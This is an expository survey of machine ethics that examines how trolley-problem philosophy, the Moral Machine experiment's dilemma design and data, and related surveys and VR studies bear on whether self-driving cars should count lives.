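# Utilitarian and non-utilitarian choice rules in machine ethics, and how aggregated human moral judgements represent them

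## Counting lives, moral rules and machines that learn from human judgements

Machine ethics is the field of research that tries to build moral considerations into the decisions of machines. In one of its best-known problems, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one group of people or another, and its software must choose which. Researchers have put versions of this choice to millions of people, fitted rules to the answers, and proposed ways of merging those rules into a single one that a car could follow. Throughout this work, researchers ask how much it should matter that one option saves more people than the other. Moral philosophers debated that question long before self-driving cars existed, and the field still uses many of their examples.

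### The trolley problem

The modern argument starts with Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which described the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill everyone on the track it takes. Foot thought we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared this with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime. The real culprit is unknown, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This also trades one life for five, but most of us are appalled by it.

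In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) moved the choice from the driver to a bystander. In the case now usually called "switch", the driver has fainted, and a bystander can turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In "push", the bystander stands on a footbridge over the track, and the only thing heavy enough to stop the trolley is a large man leaning over the railing. Pushing him would kill him and save the five. Thomson held that the bystander may throw the switch. Everyone she asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the man was not permissible.

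The number of survivors is the same in both cases, so anyone who accepts the switch and rejects the push must be responding to something else. Ordinary respondents lean the same way, though they are far from the unanimity Thomson described. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website that mostly collects judgements about self-driving cars. Averaged over countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in switch and 51% in push, and switch drew more support than push in every country. Participants were self-selected (the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men), and earlier work had found pushing more acceptable to people born after 1990. The 51% is therefore a shaky estimate of what people in general think, but the finding that switch has more support than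 push looks much more reliable.

### Utilitarian and deontological ethics

Utilitarianism is the view that one should always promote overall well-being. In *Types of Utilitarianism*, Chappell and co-authors break it into four commitments: the value of outcomes is what ultimately matters; only well-being makes an outcome valuable; a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever has it; and the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in the lives it contains.

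"Save the larger number" follows from these commitments when everyone involved has about the same to lose and nothing else depends on the choice. Otherwise it may not follow. A utilitarian choosing between two children and three people with a few weeks to live would take the difference in life expectancy into account. The theory also does not require anyone to calculate consequences when making a decision. Chappell and co-authors point out that utilitarians almost universally separate the standard that makes an act right from the procedure a person should use when deciding, and recommend familiar rules of thumb for the second. By that reasoning, a utilitarian could build a car that obeys traffic law and never counts lives, provided such cars did the most good overall. The life-counting rule, which always saves the larger number and gives every life the same weight, is therefore only a small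 part of utilitarianism, and some utilitarians would leave it out of a machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* defines deontological theories as theories about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits, and contrasts them with theories that judge acts by their outcomes. A deontologist typically holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would bring about the better result. Push is a standard example in this dispute, and the entry reviews the criticism that outcome-based theories would permit shoving the man off the bridge.

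Deontologists can count lives too, as Foot did without being a utilitarian about these cases. She distinguished a negative duty not to injure people from a positive duty to help them, and took the negative duty to be generally stricter. The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so both of his duties are negative and he should do the least injury he can, which means killing one. The judge would have to injure someone in order to help the five hostages, so their greater number does not settle the matter. On her account, numbers are decisive when the choice is only about whom to help. If one patient needs the whole supply of a scarce drug and five others need a fifth of it each, we feel bound to save the five.

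Thomson thought this explanation was incomplete, because a bystander who leaves the switch alone lets five people die but kills nobody. If killing one is always worse than letting five die, he may not touch the switch, yet she was confident that he may. In her own answer, she borrowed the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's phrase that rights "trump" utilities. Saving five people is never enough, by itself, to justify infringing the right of a sixth. But the bystander redirects an existing threat onto fewer people, and turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anybody's rights, whereas toppling a man off a footbridge does, even if he lands unhurt. This exemption for redirecting a threat fitted the cases, but Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain it. She also thought the bystander was permitted but not obliged to turn the trolley, so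 she disagreed with utilitarians even where both would accept the same act.

Some philosophers doubt that numbers should count. Thomson suspected that one of them, John Taurek, might tell the driver to flip a coin.

It is therefore risky to infer a person's moral theory from their answer. Someone who throws the switch could be a utilitarian, could agree with Thomson, or could have no theory, only a strong feeling about five people dying. Answers do carry some information. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes work by Fiery Cushman and Eric Schwitzgebel with 273 people who held graduate degrees in philosophy. Those who called themselves consequentialists (who judge acts by outcomes, as utilitarians do) endorsed sacrificing someone more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did. But this tendency among specialists gives little reason to call a member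 of the public "utilitarian" for saving five people instead of one.

### Writing rules in, or learning them from people

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, survey attempts to build ethics into machines and sort most of them into two broad approaches. In top-down design, someone chooses the principles in advance and writes them in. The systems they review use principles as varied as utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative, the laws of war, and the Highway Code, Britain's rules of the road. In bottom-up design, the designer supplies examples or judgements, from experts or the general public, and a learning procedure works out a rule that fits them. Other systems are hybrids, though Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between bottom-up and hybrid depends partly on who is classifying the system.

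The division between top-down and bottom-up approaches is separate from the one between utilitarians and deontologists. The designer of a top-down car decides whether it counts lives, and can be asked to defend that decision before the car is used. A bottom-up car learns how to treat numbers from people's judgements, and what it learns also depends on what the examples allowed those people to express. Researchers then discover from the data how much the number of lives matters.

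The largest source of such data is the Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It shows visitors a car that cannot avoid an accident and asks them to choose between what happens if the car stays on course and what happens if it swerves. A session consists of thirteen accidents, which the site generates by varying nine factors, including the number of lives, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. They argue for asking the public because even an agreement among ethicists on how cars should resolve such dilemmas would be useless if citizens disliked it and refused to adopt the cars. In their view, policymakers should know what people prefer but need not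 always go along with it.

### Choice rules and a running case

A choice rule takes the options in a dilemma, described by their features, and returns the option to choose. For two options the definition is short. Let F be the set of all the feature lists that an option can have. A choice rule is a function

c : F × F → {first, second}

so that c(x, y) = first means that the rule picks an option with features x over an option with features y.

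Under this definition, a choice rule can respond only to what is on the lists. If the lists record only how many people die, switch and push are the same input, and every rule must treat them alike. No amount of data in that form could teach a machine Thomson's distinction. The function also returns exactly one option, so it cannot represent Thomson's verdict on the switch, which is that the bystander may turn the trolley and may also leave it. A car has to take one course, but a designer who programs it to choose one of two permitted options adds something to the moral view the car is supposed to represent.

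The example from here on is a self-driving car that has lost its brakes. If it stays on course, it kills three adults crossing on red. If it swerves, it kills two adults crossing on green. The feature lists are (three die, on red, no swerve) for staying and (two die, on green, swerve) for swerving. Three simple choice rules handle this case as follows.

| Choice rule | Feature it checks first | Choice | Who dies |
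|---|---|---|---|
| Life-counting rule | How many people each option saves | Swerve | Two adults crossing on green |
| Law-first rule | Whether the people it saves are crossing legally | Stay | Three adults crossing on red |
| Ban on intervening | Whether the car leaves its course | Stay | Three adults crossing on red |

The law-first rule is a priority rule, under which numbers matter only if the traffic light doesn't distinguish the two groups. The ban on intervening is a constraint, which rules out an option however many lives it would save. Here both rules keep the car on course, but for unrelated reasons. If the three were crossing on green and the two on red, the law-first rule would switch to swerving, while the ban would still keep the car on course. The life-counting rule favours swerving in both cases.

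Neither of the last two rules should be called *the* deontological answer. The car is much closer to Foot's driver, who kills people whichever way he goes, than to the bystander assumed by the ban, who would do no harm by holding still. Foot's principle of least injury would favour swerving if the lights made no difference. Whether they do is open to argument. A defender of the law-first rule might say that the three accepted the risk when they walked out on red. Thomson considered a similar argument about her lone workman, that people who take such a job accept its dangers, and did not find it attractive. Track workmen never agree to be run down for the sake of five others, and turning the trolley would seem just as permissible if all six people were young children. The argument is stronger against pedestrians who ignore a signal, because they have at least done something, but ignoring a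 red light is far from enough to show that they should die in place of two others.

### Two senses of "utilitarian"

The word "utilitarian" turns up at two different points in this research, and the two are easily confused.

One way a rule can count lives is in the score it gives an option. A rule is utilitarian in this sense, or at least life-counting, if an option's score is the number of people it saves. In the running example, swerving scores 3 and staying scores 2.

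The other is the step that combines the views of many judges, meaning the people whose moral opinions the researchers collected. Suppose that judge i gives option x the score vᵢ(x). One way to reach a collective decision is to add the scores up,

W(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_N(x),

and choose the option with the higher total. This is utilitarian in the sense that it sums over people, and it is so whatever those people happen to care about.

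In a hypothetical case, a car will kill three people if it stays on course and two if it swerves, and three judges score the two options. Two of the judges count lives, so each gives 3 points to swerving and 2 to staying. The third cares only about the traffic light, and cares strongly, so gives 5 points to staying and none to swerving. Staying wins by 9 points to 6, and the car kills three people to spare two. Adding up the scores is utilitarian across the judges, and most of the judges count lives, yet a life-counting rule would reject the result. If the same judges had voted instead, swerving would have won by two to one.

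A choice rule can count lives without aggregating anyone's moral judgements, as when a single engineer programs a car to save the larger number of people.

Even the sum over judges is utilitarian only by analogy. The theory that Chappell and co-authors describe adds up the well-being of everyone the outcome affects, whereas W adds up the opinions of judges, most of whom are looking at a picture of strangers on a screen, and does not include the well-being of the five pedestrians.

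## How test dilemmas encode more lives versus fewer

A survey can measure how the number of lives at stake affects people's choices only if its dilemmas vary that number. The Moral Machine does this in what its designers call the "Utilitarianism" dimension, where the term means counting the lives within a choice.

### Building a dilemma

In the supplement to their article, Awad and colleagues explain how the site generates these dilemmas. It has a cast of twenty characters. Eighteen are human, among them a boy, an elderly woman, a male doctor, a pregnant woman, a homeless person and a criminal. The other two are a dog and a cat. To build a dilemma about numbers, the generator takes four steps:

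1. It draws a whole number z from 1 to 4.
2. It draws z characters from the twenty, allowing repeats, and puts the same characters on both sides.
3. It draws a second whole number u, from 1 to 5 − z.
4. It draws u extra characters from the twenty, again allowing repeats, and puts all of them on one side.

The smaller side has z characters and the larger has z + u, which is at most five. The utilitarian attribute records which side is larger.

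This procedure could produce the running case, with three adults on one side and two on the other. If z is 2 and the generator draws a man and a woman, each side starts with one of each, and u can be 1, 2 or 3. If u is 1 and the extra character is a second man, the result is two men and a woman against one man and one woman.

The generator makes three more random choices to place these people on a road. The first sets which group dies if the car stays on course and which dies if it swerves. The second sets whether both groups are pedestrians or one is inside the car, facing a concrete barrier. The third sets the crossing signals. If both groups are pedestrians, either neither has a signal or one has a green light and the other a red one. If one group is in the car, the pedestrians may have a green light, a red light or no signal, and the passengers have no signal.

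Any pair of groups can appear in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 such settings. The generator picks the setting regardless of which group is larger, so larger groups are no more likely than smaller ones to be crossing legally or sitting in the car. If larger groups usually crossed on green, it would be unclear whether respondents chose to save them for their number or for crossing legally. Awad and colleagues showed settings without signals more often than the others and reweighted the answers to correct for this.

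A visitor to the Moral Machine sees all the features of a dilemma at once, and might respond to the combination in ways that averages hide. *Life and death decisions* describes a simplified replication that tested each feature by itself, including a choice between killing many people and killing few. Its results closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, so combining the features probably did not distort the overall pattern much.

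The supplement's instructions for generating scenarios are precise enough for other researchers to reuse. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) used them to generate 50,000 new scenarios, which were then presented to chatbots.

### How much of the experiment concerns numbers

Each session on the site has thirteen dilemmas, two from each of the six main dimensions and one that is entirely random. The scenario counts below come from the supplement and exclude the 18 settings.

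| Dimension | Distinct scenarios | Dilemmas per session | Group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1,168,629 | 2 | Always unequal |
| Species | 193,038 | 2 | Always equal |
| Social value | 58,547 | 2 | Always equal |
| Gender | 791 | 2 | Always equal |
| Age | 461 | 2 | Always equal |
| Fitness | 461 | 2 | Always equal |
| Entirely random | Billions | 1 | Equal or unequal |

The six main dimensions contain 1,421,927 distinct scenarios, and 82% of them compare more lives with fewer. There are so many because the generator can draw both the matched characters and the extra ones from the full cast, whereas age scenarios use only six fixed pairings, such as a boy against an elderly man. The percentage is a poor guide to how much the experiment emphasises numbers, because each session of thirteen dilemmas includes two about numbers, the same as for age.

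The published count is also slightly too high. Its formula includes 53,129 arrangements in which the smaller side is empty, and the generator cannot produce these because z is at least 1. Following the four steps exactly gives 1,115,500 scenarios. The correction does not change the experiment's findings.

Two dilemmas in thirteen would amount to about 6.1 million of the decisions the site collected. With the 18 settings included, there are more than 20 million distinct dilemmas about numbers, so nobody saw most of them. Researchers therefore cannot look up how people judged one particular accident and have to pool answers across scenarios that share a feature.

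That works well for the whole population but provides little evidence about any one person. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) fitted a separate model to each of 1,303,778 participants using 18,254,285 comparisons, or 14 per person. Only about two of those would come from the Utilitarianism dimension. A participant who ignores numbers and always keeps the car on course has a one in four chance of saving the larger group both times, in which case their answers to those two dilemmas would match those of someone who follows the life-counting rule.

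Awad and colleagues report almost identical sample sizes, about 1.52 million each, for differences of one, two, three and four characters. But if every permitted value is equally likely at each draw, the four steps should produce a difference of one character in 52% of these dilemmas, two in 27%, three in 15% and four in 6%. Four against five would be the most common pairing, at a quarter of the total. Perhaps the site drew the difference first and then the size of the smaller group, but Awad and colleagues do not explain the mismatch in the article or its supplement. It matters somewhat because an average over all the dilemmas about numbers combines the effects of one to four extra characters, weighted by how often each difference appeared.

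### How the public data file records it

The documentation for the public data describes the columns one by one. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) reproduces it, together with an example of a dilemma about numbers. Each dilemma takes up two rows, one for each group that might die. These are the main columns in the example:

| Column | First row | Second row | Meaning |
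|---|---|---|---|
| ScenarioType | Utilitarian | Utilitarian | The dimension |
| AttributeLevel | Less | More | Whether this group is the smaller or the larger |
| NumberOfCharacters | 4 | 5 | Size of this group |
| DiffNumberOFCharacters | 1 | 1 | Difference in size, from 0 to 4 |
| Intervention | 0 | 1 | 0 if the group dies when the car stays, 1 if it dies when the car swerves |
| Barrier | 1 | 0 | 1 for passengers, 0 for pedestrians |
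| CrossingSignal | 0 | 1 | 0 for no signal, 1 for green, 2 for red |
| Saved | 1 | 0 | 1 if the visitor spared this group |

If the car stays on course, it hits a barrier and kills its four passengers. If it swerves, it kills five pedestrians who are crossing legally. This visitor chose to swerve, which saves the smaller group and kills the larger. Twenty more columns give the number of each character in the group.

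At first the site did not record which dimension a dilemma belonged to, so the early dilemmas about numbers can't be selected directly. The team later wrote code to infer the dimension from the characters and stored the results in the ScenarioType column. This column can mislabel entirely random dilemmas that happen to fit one of the six dimensions. A second column, ScenarioTypeStrict, holds the dimension the site recorded, but it is blank for the early dilemmas. When the team filtered by dimension for the published figures, they required both columns to agree, which excluded the early dilemmas.

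AttributeLevel records only which group is larger, so one against two and one against five both appear as "Less" and "More". A separate column gives the size of the difference. Researchers who reuse the data decide how much of this information to keep. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) codes each attribute only as "same", "less" or "more" in the second outcome compared with the first. A rule trained on that version cannot learn that saving four extra people matters more than saving one. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) keeps the group sizes and the counts for all twenty characters, so a model can in principle respond to the size of the difference.

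*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses 200 purpose-built scenarios in which the car can go in any of three directions instead of two. Each scenario lists the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction, along with physical details such as the car's speed. This format is closer to what a car's software would have to work with, though the set is tiny compared with the Moral Machine's.

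### Extra lives that are not human

NumberOfCharacters is the sum of all twenty character columns, including the dog and the cat. In the documentation's example, the passengers are a baby in a stroller, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat, and the pedestrians are the same four characters plus a male athlete. The file therefore records four against five, although there are only three people in the car and four on the road. A pregnant woman counts as one character.

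A cat on each side doesn't change which side has more people. But the generator can draw an animal as the extra character. If the second man in the running case were a dog, the file would still label that side "More" and give a difference of 1, even though two people die whichever way the car goes.

The published analysis appears to keep these cases. Awad and colleagues restricted the scenarios for three of the nine attributes (social status, legality, and whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians) and used every scenario for the others, including the number of characters. The article's text mostly refers to "sparing more lives", while its main figure uses the more accurate "sparing more characters".

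If all twenty characters are equally likely, the extra characters are all animals in roughly 3% to 5.5% of the dilemmas about numbers, depending on how often each difference in size came up. These cases probably make people look slightly less concerned about numbers than they are, since many will care less about one more dog than about one more person. About as often, the matched characters are all animals and the extra one is human, as when the visitor chooses between killing a cat and killing a cat and a woman. Nearly everyone will save the woman, and the file will record a choice to save the larger number. Both distortions are small and they work in opposite directions, so they are unlikely to change the overall result. Someone studying human lives in particular could still use the character columns to remove both.

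### What matching the characters achieves

Every character in the smaller group has a counterpart in the larger one, so a visitor who thinks doctors matter more than criminals has no reason on that account to favour the smaller group. This matching also roughly balances life expectancy between the groups. A utilitarian who counts the years of life lost will therefore usually make the same choice as one who counts lives, and researchers cannot tell from the answers which rule a visitor has in mind.

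In *Moral machines*, a graduate thesis on the project, Awad describes the larger side as Pareto dominating the smaller. In economics, one outcome Pareto dominates another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The description fits only if people of the same type are interchangeable. Saving the larger group is much worse for the woman in the smaller group, who is a different person from the woman in the larger group. The dilemma is still a choice about who dies so that others can live, and a philosopher like Taurek, who doubts that numbers should count, has as much reason to object to it as to the original trolley problem.

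Because of this matching, the dilemmas weigh the number of lives against few other considerations. A visitor might save the smaller group because it is crossing legally, because it is in the car, or because saving the larger one means swerving, but never has to decide how many elderly people would outweigh a child. The other five dimensions do not test such trade-offs either, because both sides always have the same number of characters. One boy may face one elderly man, but never two. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of numbers can be studied only in the Utilitarianism dimension and the entirely random dilemmas.

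A random dilemma can put one child against five elderly people. One random dilemma per session would give about three million answers. That is plenty to estimate how people in general weigh age against the number of lives, but a single answer reveals almost nothing about how one person weighs them.

### Large numbers, risk and other blind spots

No group in the dilemmas has more than five members. Some deontologists think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save five but permissible when enough lives are at stake, perhaps a thousand. A visitor who would have the car swerve into one person to save a thousand, but never to save five, gives the same answers as a visitor who would never have it swerve. The data also don't show whether people who count carefully up to five would care about the difference between 1,000 deaths and 2,000. A machine that had to choose between large groups would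 be extrapolating from very small ones.

Every death in the experiment is also certain. The site has icons for injuries and unknown outcomes, but it uses them only in a separate mode where visitors design their own scenarios. Awad and colleagues call this certainty "technologically unrealistic" and say they needed it to keep the project tractable. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but anyone who wants to program a car with the results still lacks data on how people judge uncertain outcomes. Suppose that staying on course has a one in four chance of killing five people, while swerving is sure to kill one. The expected number of deaths is 1.25 for staying and 1 for swerving, so a rule that minimises expected deaths would swerve. A person might prefer to stay, for the three in four chance that nobody dies. The rule and the person could both save the larger group in every dilemma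 in the experiment, so Moral Machine data could not distinguish them.

None of the self-driving dilemmas is equivalent to pushing the man off the footbridge. The car always kills one group, either by running into them or by crashing with them inside, and no one's body is used to stop it. The site also offers the classic trolley cases, but in a separate mode whose answers are not part of these results. A visitor who would throw the switch but refuse to push therefore cannot express that distinction in the self-driving dilemmas.

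Visitors must also choose one of the two groups. *Life and death decisions* calls this format "forced inequality". Someone who thinks the car should toss a coin cannot say so, and if they pick a group at random, their answers will look like those of someone who didn't notice how many people were on each side.

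## How strongly people favour saving more lives, and how far the question decides the answer

The Moral Machine experiment used conjoint analysis, a survey method, to estimate how much each feature of a dilemma matters to respondents. The estimate for each feature is called its average marginal component effect (AMCE). For the utilitarian attribute, the AMCE is the average change in the probability that respondents spare a group when it is the larger of the two instead of the smaller.

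### How the AMCE works

Let s be one combination of the other features, such as who is inside the car and what the signals show, and let p(s) be its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

AMCE = Σₛ p(s) × [P(spared | larger, s) − P(spared | smaller, s)]

Suppose a survey has only two kinds of dilemma. When both groups are on foot, respondents save the larger group 80% of the time and the smaller group 20%, a difference of 0.60. When one group is inside the car, they save the larger group 70% of the time and the smaller group 30%, a difference of 0.40. If the two kinds are equally common, the AMCE is 0.50. But one group is inside the car in two thirds of the Moral Machine's 18 settings, and with those weights the same answers give an AMCE of 0.47. The AMCE therefore depends partly on the mix of dilemmas the researchers chose.

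The AMCE for the number of lives is simpler to interpret, because respondents must save either the larger group or the smaller one. If they save the larger group in a share q of the dilemmas, the AMCE is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. It is 0 if they save the larger group half the time and 1 if they always save it. An AMCE of 0.5 means they save the larger group in three dilemmas out of four.

Awad and colleagues make three assumptions to interpret this difference as the effect of group size. They assume that a respondent's answer does not depend on earlier dilemmas, that it does not depend on which outcome appears on the left of the screen, and that the generator assigns each group's features at random, with some probability of producing every combination under study. Some combinations can never appear (passengers never have a traffic signal, for example), so for those features the team compares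 only groups that could have had either value.

The team could test the first two assumptions by computing the AMCEs separately for each dilemma position in a session, from first to thirteenth, and then for left-hand and right-hand outcomes. The estimates were very similar each time. None of the assumptions concerns how people reach their answers, so a large AMCE is not evidence that people add up weighted features.

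### The worldwide estimate

In the main analysis, the number of characters has the second-largest AMCE of the nine attributes. Only the preference for humans over pets is stronger, and age comes third at 0.49. Awad and colleagues chart the estimate for number without printing the figure, but it is roughly 0.5, so respondents saved the larger group in about three quarters of the dilemmas. The preference for keeping the car on course has an AMCE of 0.06, or a split of 53% to 47%.

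The chart also gives separate effects for one, two, three and four extra characters. The effect grows with each extra character, and the effect of two is about equal to the overall average. The four sample sizes are nearly equal, so if the growth were steady, the average would fall midway between the effects of two and three. The growth must therefore slow down, with the step from one extra life to two changing more answers than the step from three to four. Someone who followed the life-counting rule would save the larger group every time, whatever the difference, so their answers would not show this pattern.

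The number of lives ranked second partly because the groups in the dilemmas were small. It would probably have had a larger effect if the dilemmas had set one person against fifty.

Respondents were mostly young, male and college-educated, but this seems to have little effect on the result. Among the 492,921 users who completed a demographic survey, every subgroup the team compared preferred saving more lives, including older and younger people, men and women, and conservatives and progressives. When the team reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education, the five strongest effects kept their order. Reweighting can't correct for differences between people who visit such a website and people of the same age and income who don't.

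### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues computed separate AMCEs for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The AMCEs for number of lives range from roughly 0.40 to 0.60, which means that respondents in all 130 countries usually saved the larger group, from about 70% of the time at the low end to 80% at the high end.

The preference for saving more lives is stronger in countries that score high on individualism, a measure of how much a culture emphasises personal freedom and achievement over group membership. Across 87 countries, the rank correlation between the two is 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Awad and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause, but they suggest that individualistic cultures stress the distinctive value of each person, so more people means more value. This is plausible, though the opposite result would have been just as easy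 to explain, since a culture that puts the group first might be expected to sacrifice one member for several.

Careless answering might explain the differences between countries, but the evidence is mixed. Random clicking pulls every AMCE towards zero, so countries where people answered more carelessly would show weaker preferences of every kind. Consistent with this, countries that favour the larger group more strongly also tend to favour the young more strongly, with a correlation of 0.65. But the correlation between favouring the larger group and favouring humans over pets is only 0.11, and carelessness should have weakened both preferences.

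### Why the average does not count life-counters

An AMCE of 0.5 does not justify concluding that half of all people, or three quarters, follow the life-counting rule. For example, two imaginary populations might judge dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. Half of the dilemmas have no signals, and in the other half one group has a green light and the other a red one.

In the first population, half the people follow the life-counting rule and half always keep the car on course. The life-counters save the larger group every time. The others save it half the time, because chance decides which group is in the car's path. Overall, this population saves the larger group in 75% of dilemmas, and the AMCE is 0.5.

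In the second population, everyone follows the law-first rule and uses numbers only to break ties. Without signals, they always save the larger group. With signals, they save whoever is crossing on green, which is the larger group half the time. Overall, they also save the larger group 75% of the time, and the AMCE is again 0.5, although nobody follows the life-counting rule.

In the running case, half of the first population would have the car swerve into the two adults crossing on green, and none of the second would.

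The average only sets an upper limit on the share of people who always save the larger group. If people save the larger group in 75% of dilemmas, and each answers the same number of dilemmas, then at most 75% of them can be saving it every time, and the true share could be as low as zero. A better estimate requires each person to answer many more dilemmas about the number of lives saved than a Moral Machine session provides.

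### Driving studies in virtual reality

Instead of showing people pictures, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had 189 participants drive a virtual car. There were figures in both lanes, so participants had to hit whoever was in one lane or the other. In three of the trials, one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six adults stood in the other. Seven participants hit the group of two, twelve hit the group of four, and seven hit the group of six.

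Between 94% and 96% of participants saved the larger group in each of the three trials, which would be an AMCE of about 0.9. Every participant faced all three trials, so at least 163 of the 189 (86%) saved the larger group every time, even if a different person was responsible each time it was hit.

This is much higher than in the Moral Machine, probably because people had little else to respond to. The figures were all standing adults on an ordinary two-lane road, with no traffic signals and no passengers to protect. When two groups differ only in number, nearly everyone chooses to save the larger one. We can infer little from this result about how people weigh the number of lives against other considerations.

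Faulhaber and colleagues tested saving more people against staying off the sidewalk. In one set of trials, a single adult stood on the sidewalk and between two and six adults stood on the street. Most participants drove onto the sidewalk to save the larger group, even when it had only two people. The researchers then looked for each participant's switch point, the group size at which that person starts to save the group. Changing only 2.56% of the decisions would have made every participant perfectly consistent with their own switch point. The single switch point that best fitted the whole sample was between two and three people.

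In the other set, participants could avoid a group of two to seven people only by driving off a cliff. The best-fitting switch point here was between four and five people, although about half the participants were willing to drive off the cliff even for the smallest groups. Participants were in no real danger in the simulator, so this is weak evidence about what people would do in a real car. Some also said afterwards that the car was moving too slowly to kill anyone. One of them drove into the group to stop the car, reasoning that injuries were better than going off a cliff.

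In a second virtual-reality driving study, *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) gave 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, either four seconds or one second to choose which of two obstacles to hit. Most of the obstacles were single people, animals or objects, so the experiment provides little direct evidence on how the number of lives affects choices. But in some trials one lane was empty, and hitting the only obstacle was almost certainly a mistake. Participants hit it in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds, and in 12.0% when they had one. Their moral choices were also less consistent with one second.

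People still seem to favour saving more lives under time pressure when the number of lives is all they have to consider. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Skulmowski and co-authors in which participants sat in the cockpit of a virtual trolley and had 2.5 seconds to react. They saved the group over the single person in 96% of trials.

The medium can matter a great deal in other dilemmas. In another experiment that Sütfeld and colleagues review, only about 10% of people who read a description of the footbridge case endorsed pushing the man, but participants in virtual reality pushed him in up to 70% of trials, with the same number of lives at stake.

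### The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles

Visitors to the Moral Machine judge crashes involving strangers, but someone buying a car may be one of the people who would die in it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. People's answers depended heavily on whether they were asked about morality, buying or the law.

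| Question | Participants | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 182 | 76% said yes |
| How likely would you be to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a family member to minimise deaths? | 259 | Median 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that always protects its passengers |
| Should the law make cars sacrifice a passenger to save ten pedestrians? | 376 | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 (95% confidence interval 33 to 46) |
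| How likely would you be to buy a car if the government required such sacrifices? | 393 | Median 21 out of 100, against 59 without the requirement |

In another of the surveys, with 451 participants, Bonnefon and colleagues varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved, and participants strongly preferred the sacrifice once it would save five or more.

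Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, where each person is tempted by an option that leaves everyone worse off if they all choose it. People think the roads would be better if all cars minimised deaths, and they would like others to own such cars, but they would rather ride in one that protects them. Regulation is the usual remedy, but most participants didn't want it. The researchers warn that a legal requirement could lead to more deaths if it put people off self-driving cars that would have prevented many ordinary accidents. They also note that they measured opinion at the very beginning of a public debate, and that it might change.

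People's reluctance to buy a car that minimises deaths apparently comes from the risk of being sacrificed themselves, rather than from an objection to saving the greater number. In a survey of 267 people, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms to show how moral they thought each one was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they would be to buy it. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people received many points on all three questions. One that killed its own passenger to save ten received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use by others, but only 33 for buying.

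### Perspective and time to think

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) tested the effects of perspective more directly, in seven studies that used pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. They asked participants to imagine being the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer. In four of the six online studies, they also told half the participants to answer within five seconds and gave the rest thirty.

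In the second study, a car carrying one passenger would hit a barrier and kill the passenger unless it swerved into a pedestrian. The third study put two passengers in the car and kept the single pedestrian. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose to sacrifice the pedestrian.

| Perspective | One passenger, quick answer | One passenger, slow answer | Two passengers, quick answer | Two passengers, slow answer |
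|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% | 60.0% |
| Passenger | 22.0% | 41.3% | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| Observer | 22.4% | 29.1% | 26.4% | 42.2% |

The second passenger made participants more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, as one would expect if they cared how many people were saved. But observers with time to think still saved the two passengers only 42% of the time, and observers in a hurry only 26%. By contrast, 96% of drivers in Faulhaber and colleagues' simulator saved two people over one. In the pedestrian dilemma, a strong reluctance to harm someone on foot evidently weighed against the preference for saving more people.

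The extra passenger mattered more to people who answered slowly, whichever perspective they took. Frank and colleagues interpret this as a shift between two ways of deciding, in which people who answer quickly follow a deontological rule against harming innocent pedestrians and people who answer slowly weigh up the lives. Random mistakes under pressure could not produce the pattern by themselves, because they would have moved the quick answers towards 50%, and most of the quick answers are further from 50% than the slow ones.

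There are two reasons for caution, though. The third study had only 286 participants after exclusions, about 48 in each cell of the table, so the jump from 4.3% to 60.0% is a rough estimate at best. (The fourth study, in which the second passenger was a child, found a similar jump, from 11.5% to 56.6%.) Also, the survey software did not enforce the time limits, so the researchers excluded people in the slow condition who answered in under seven seconds and people in the quick condition who took longer. In the first study, this removed a quarter of the sample. The people left in the slow group had chosen to take their time, and they may differ from the others in other ways too.

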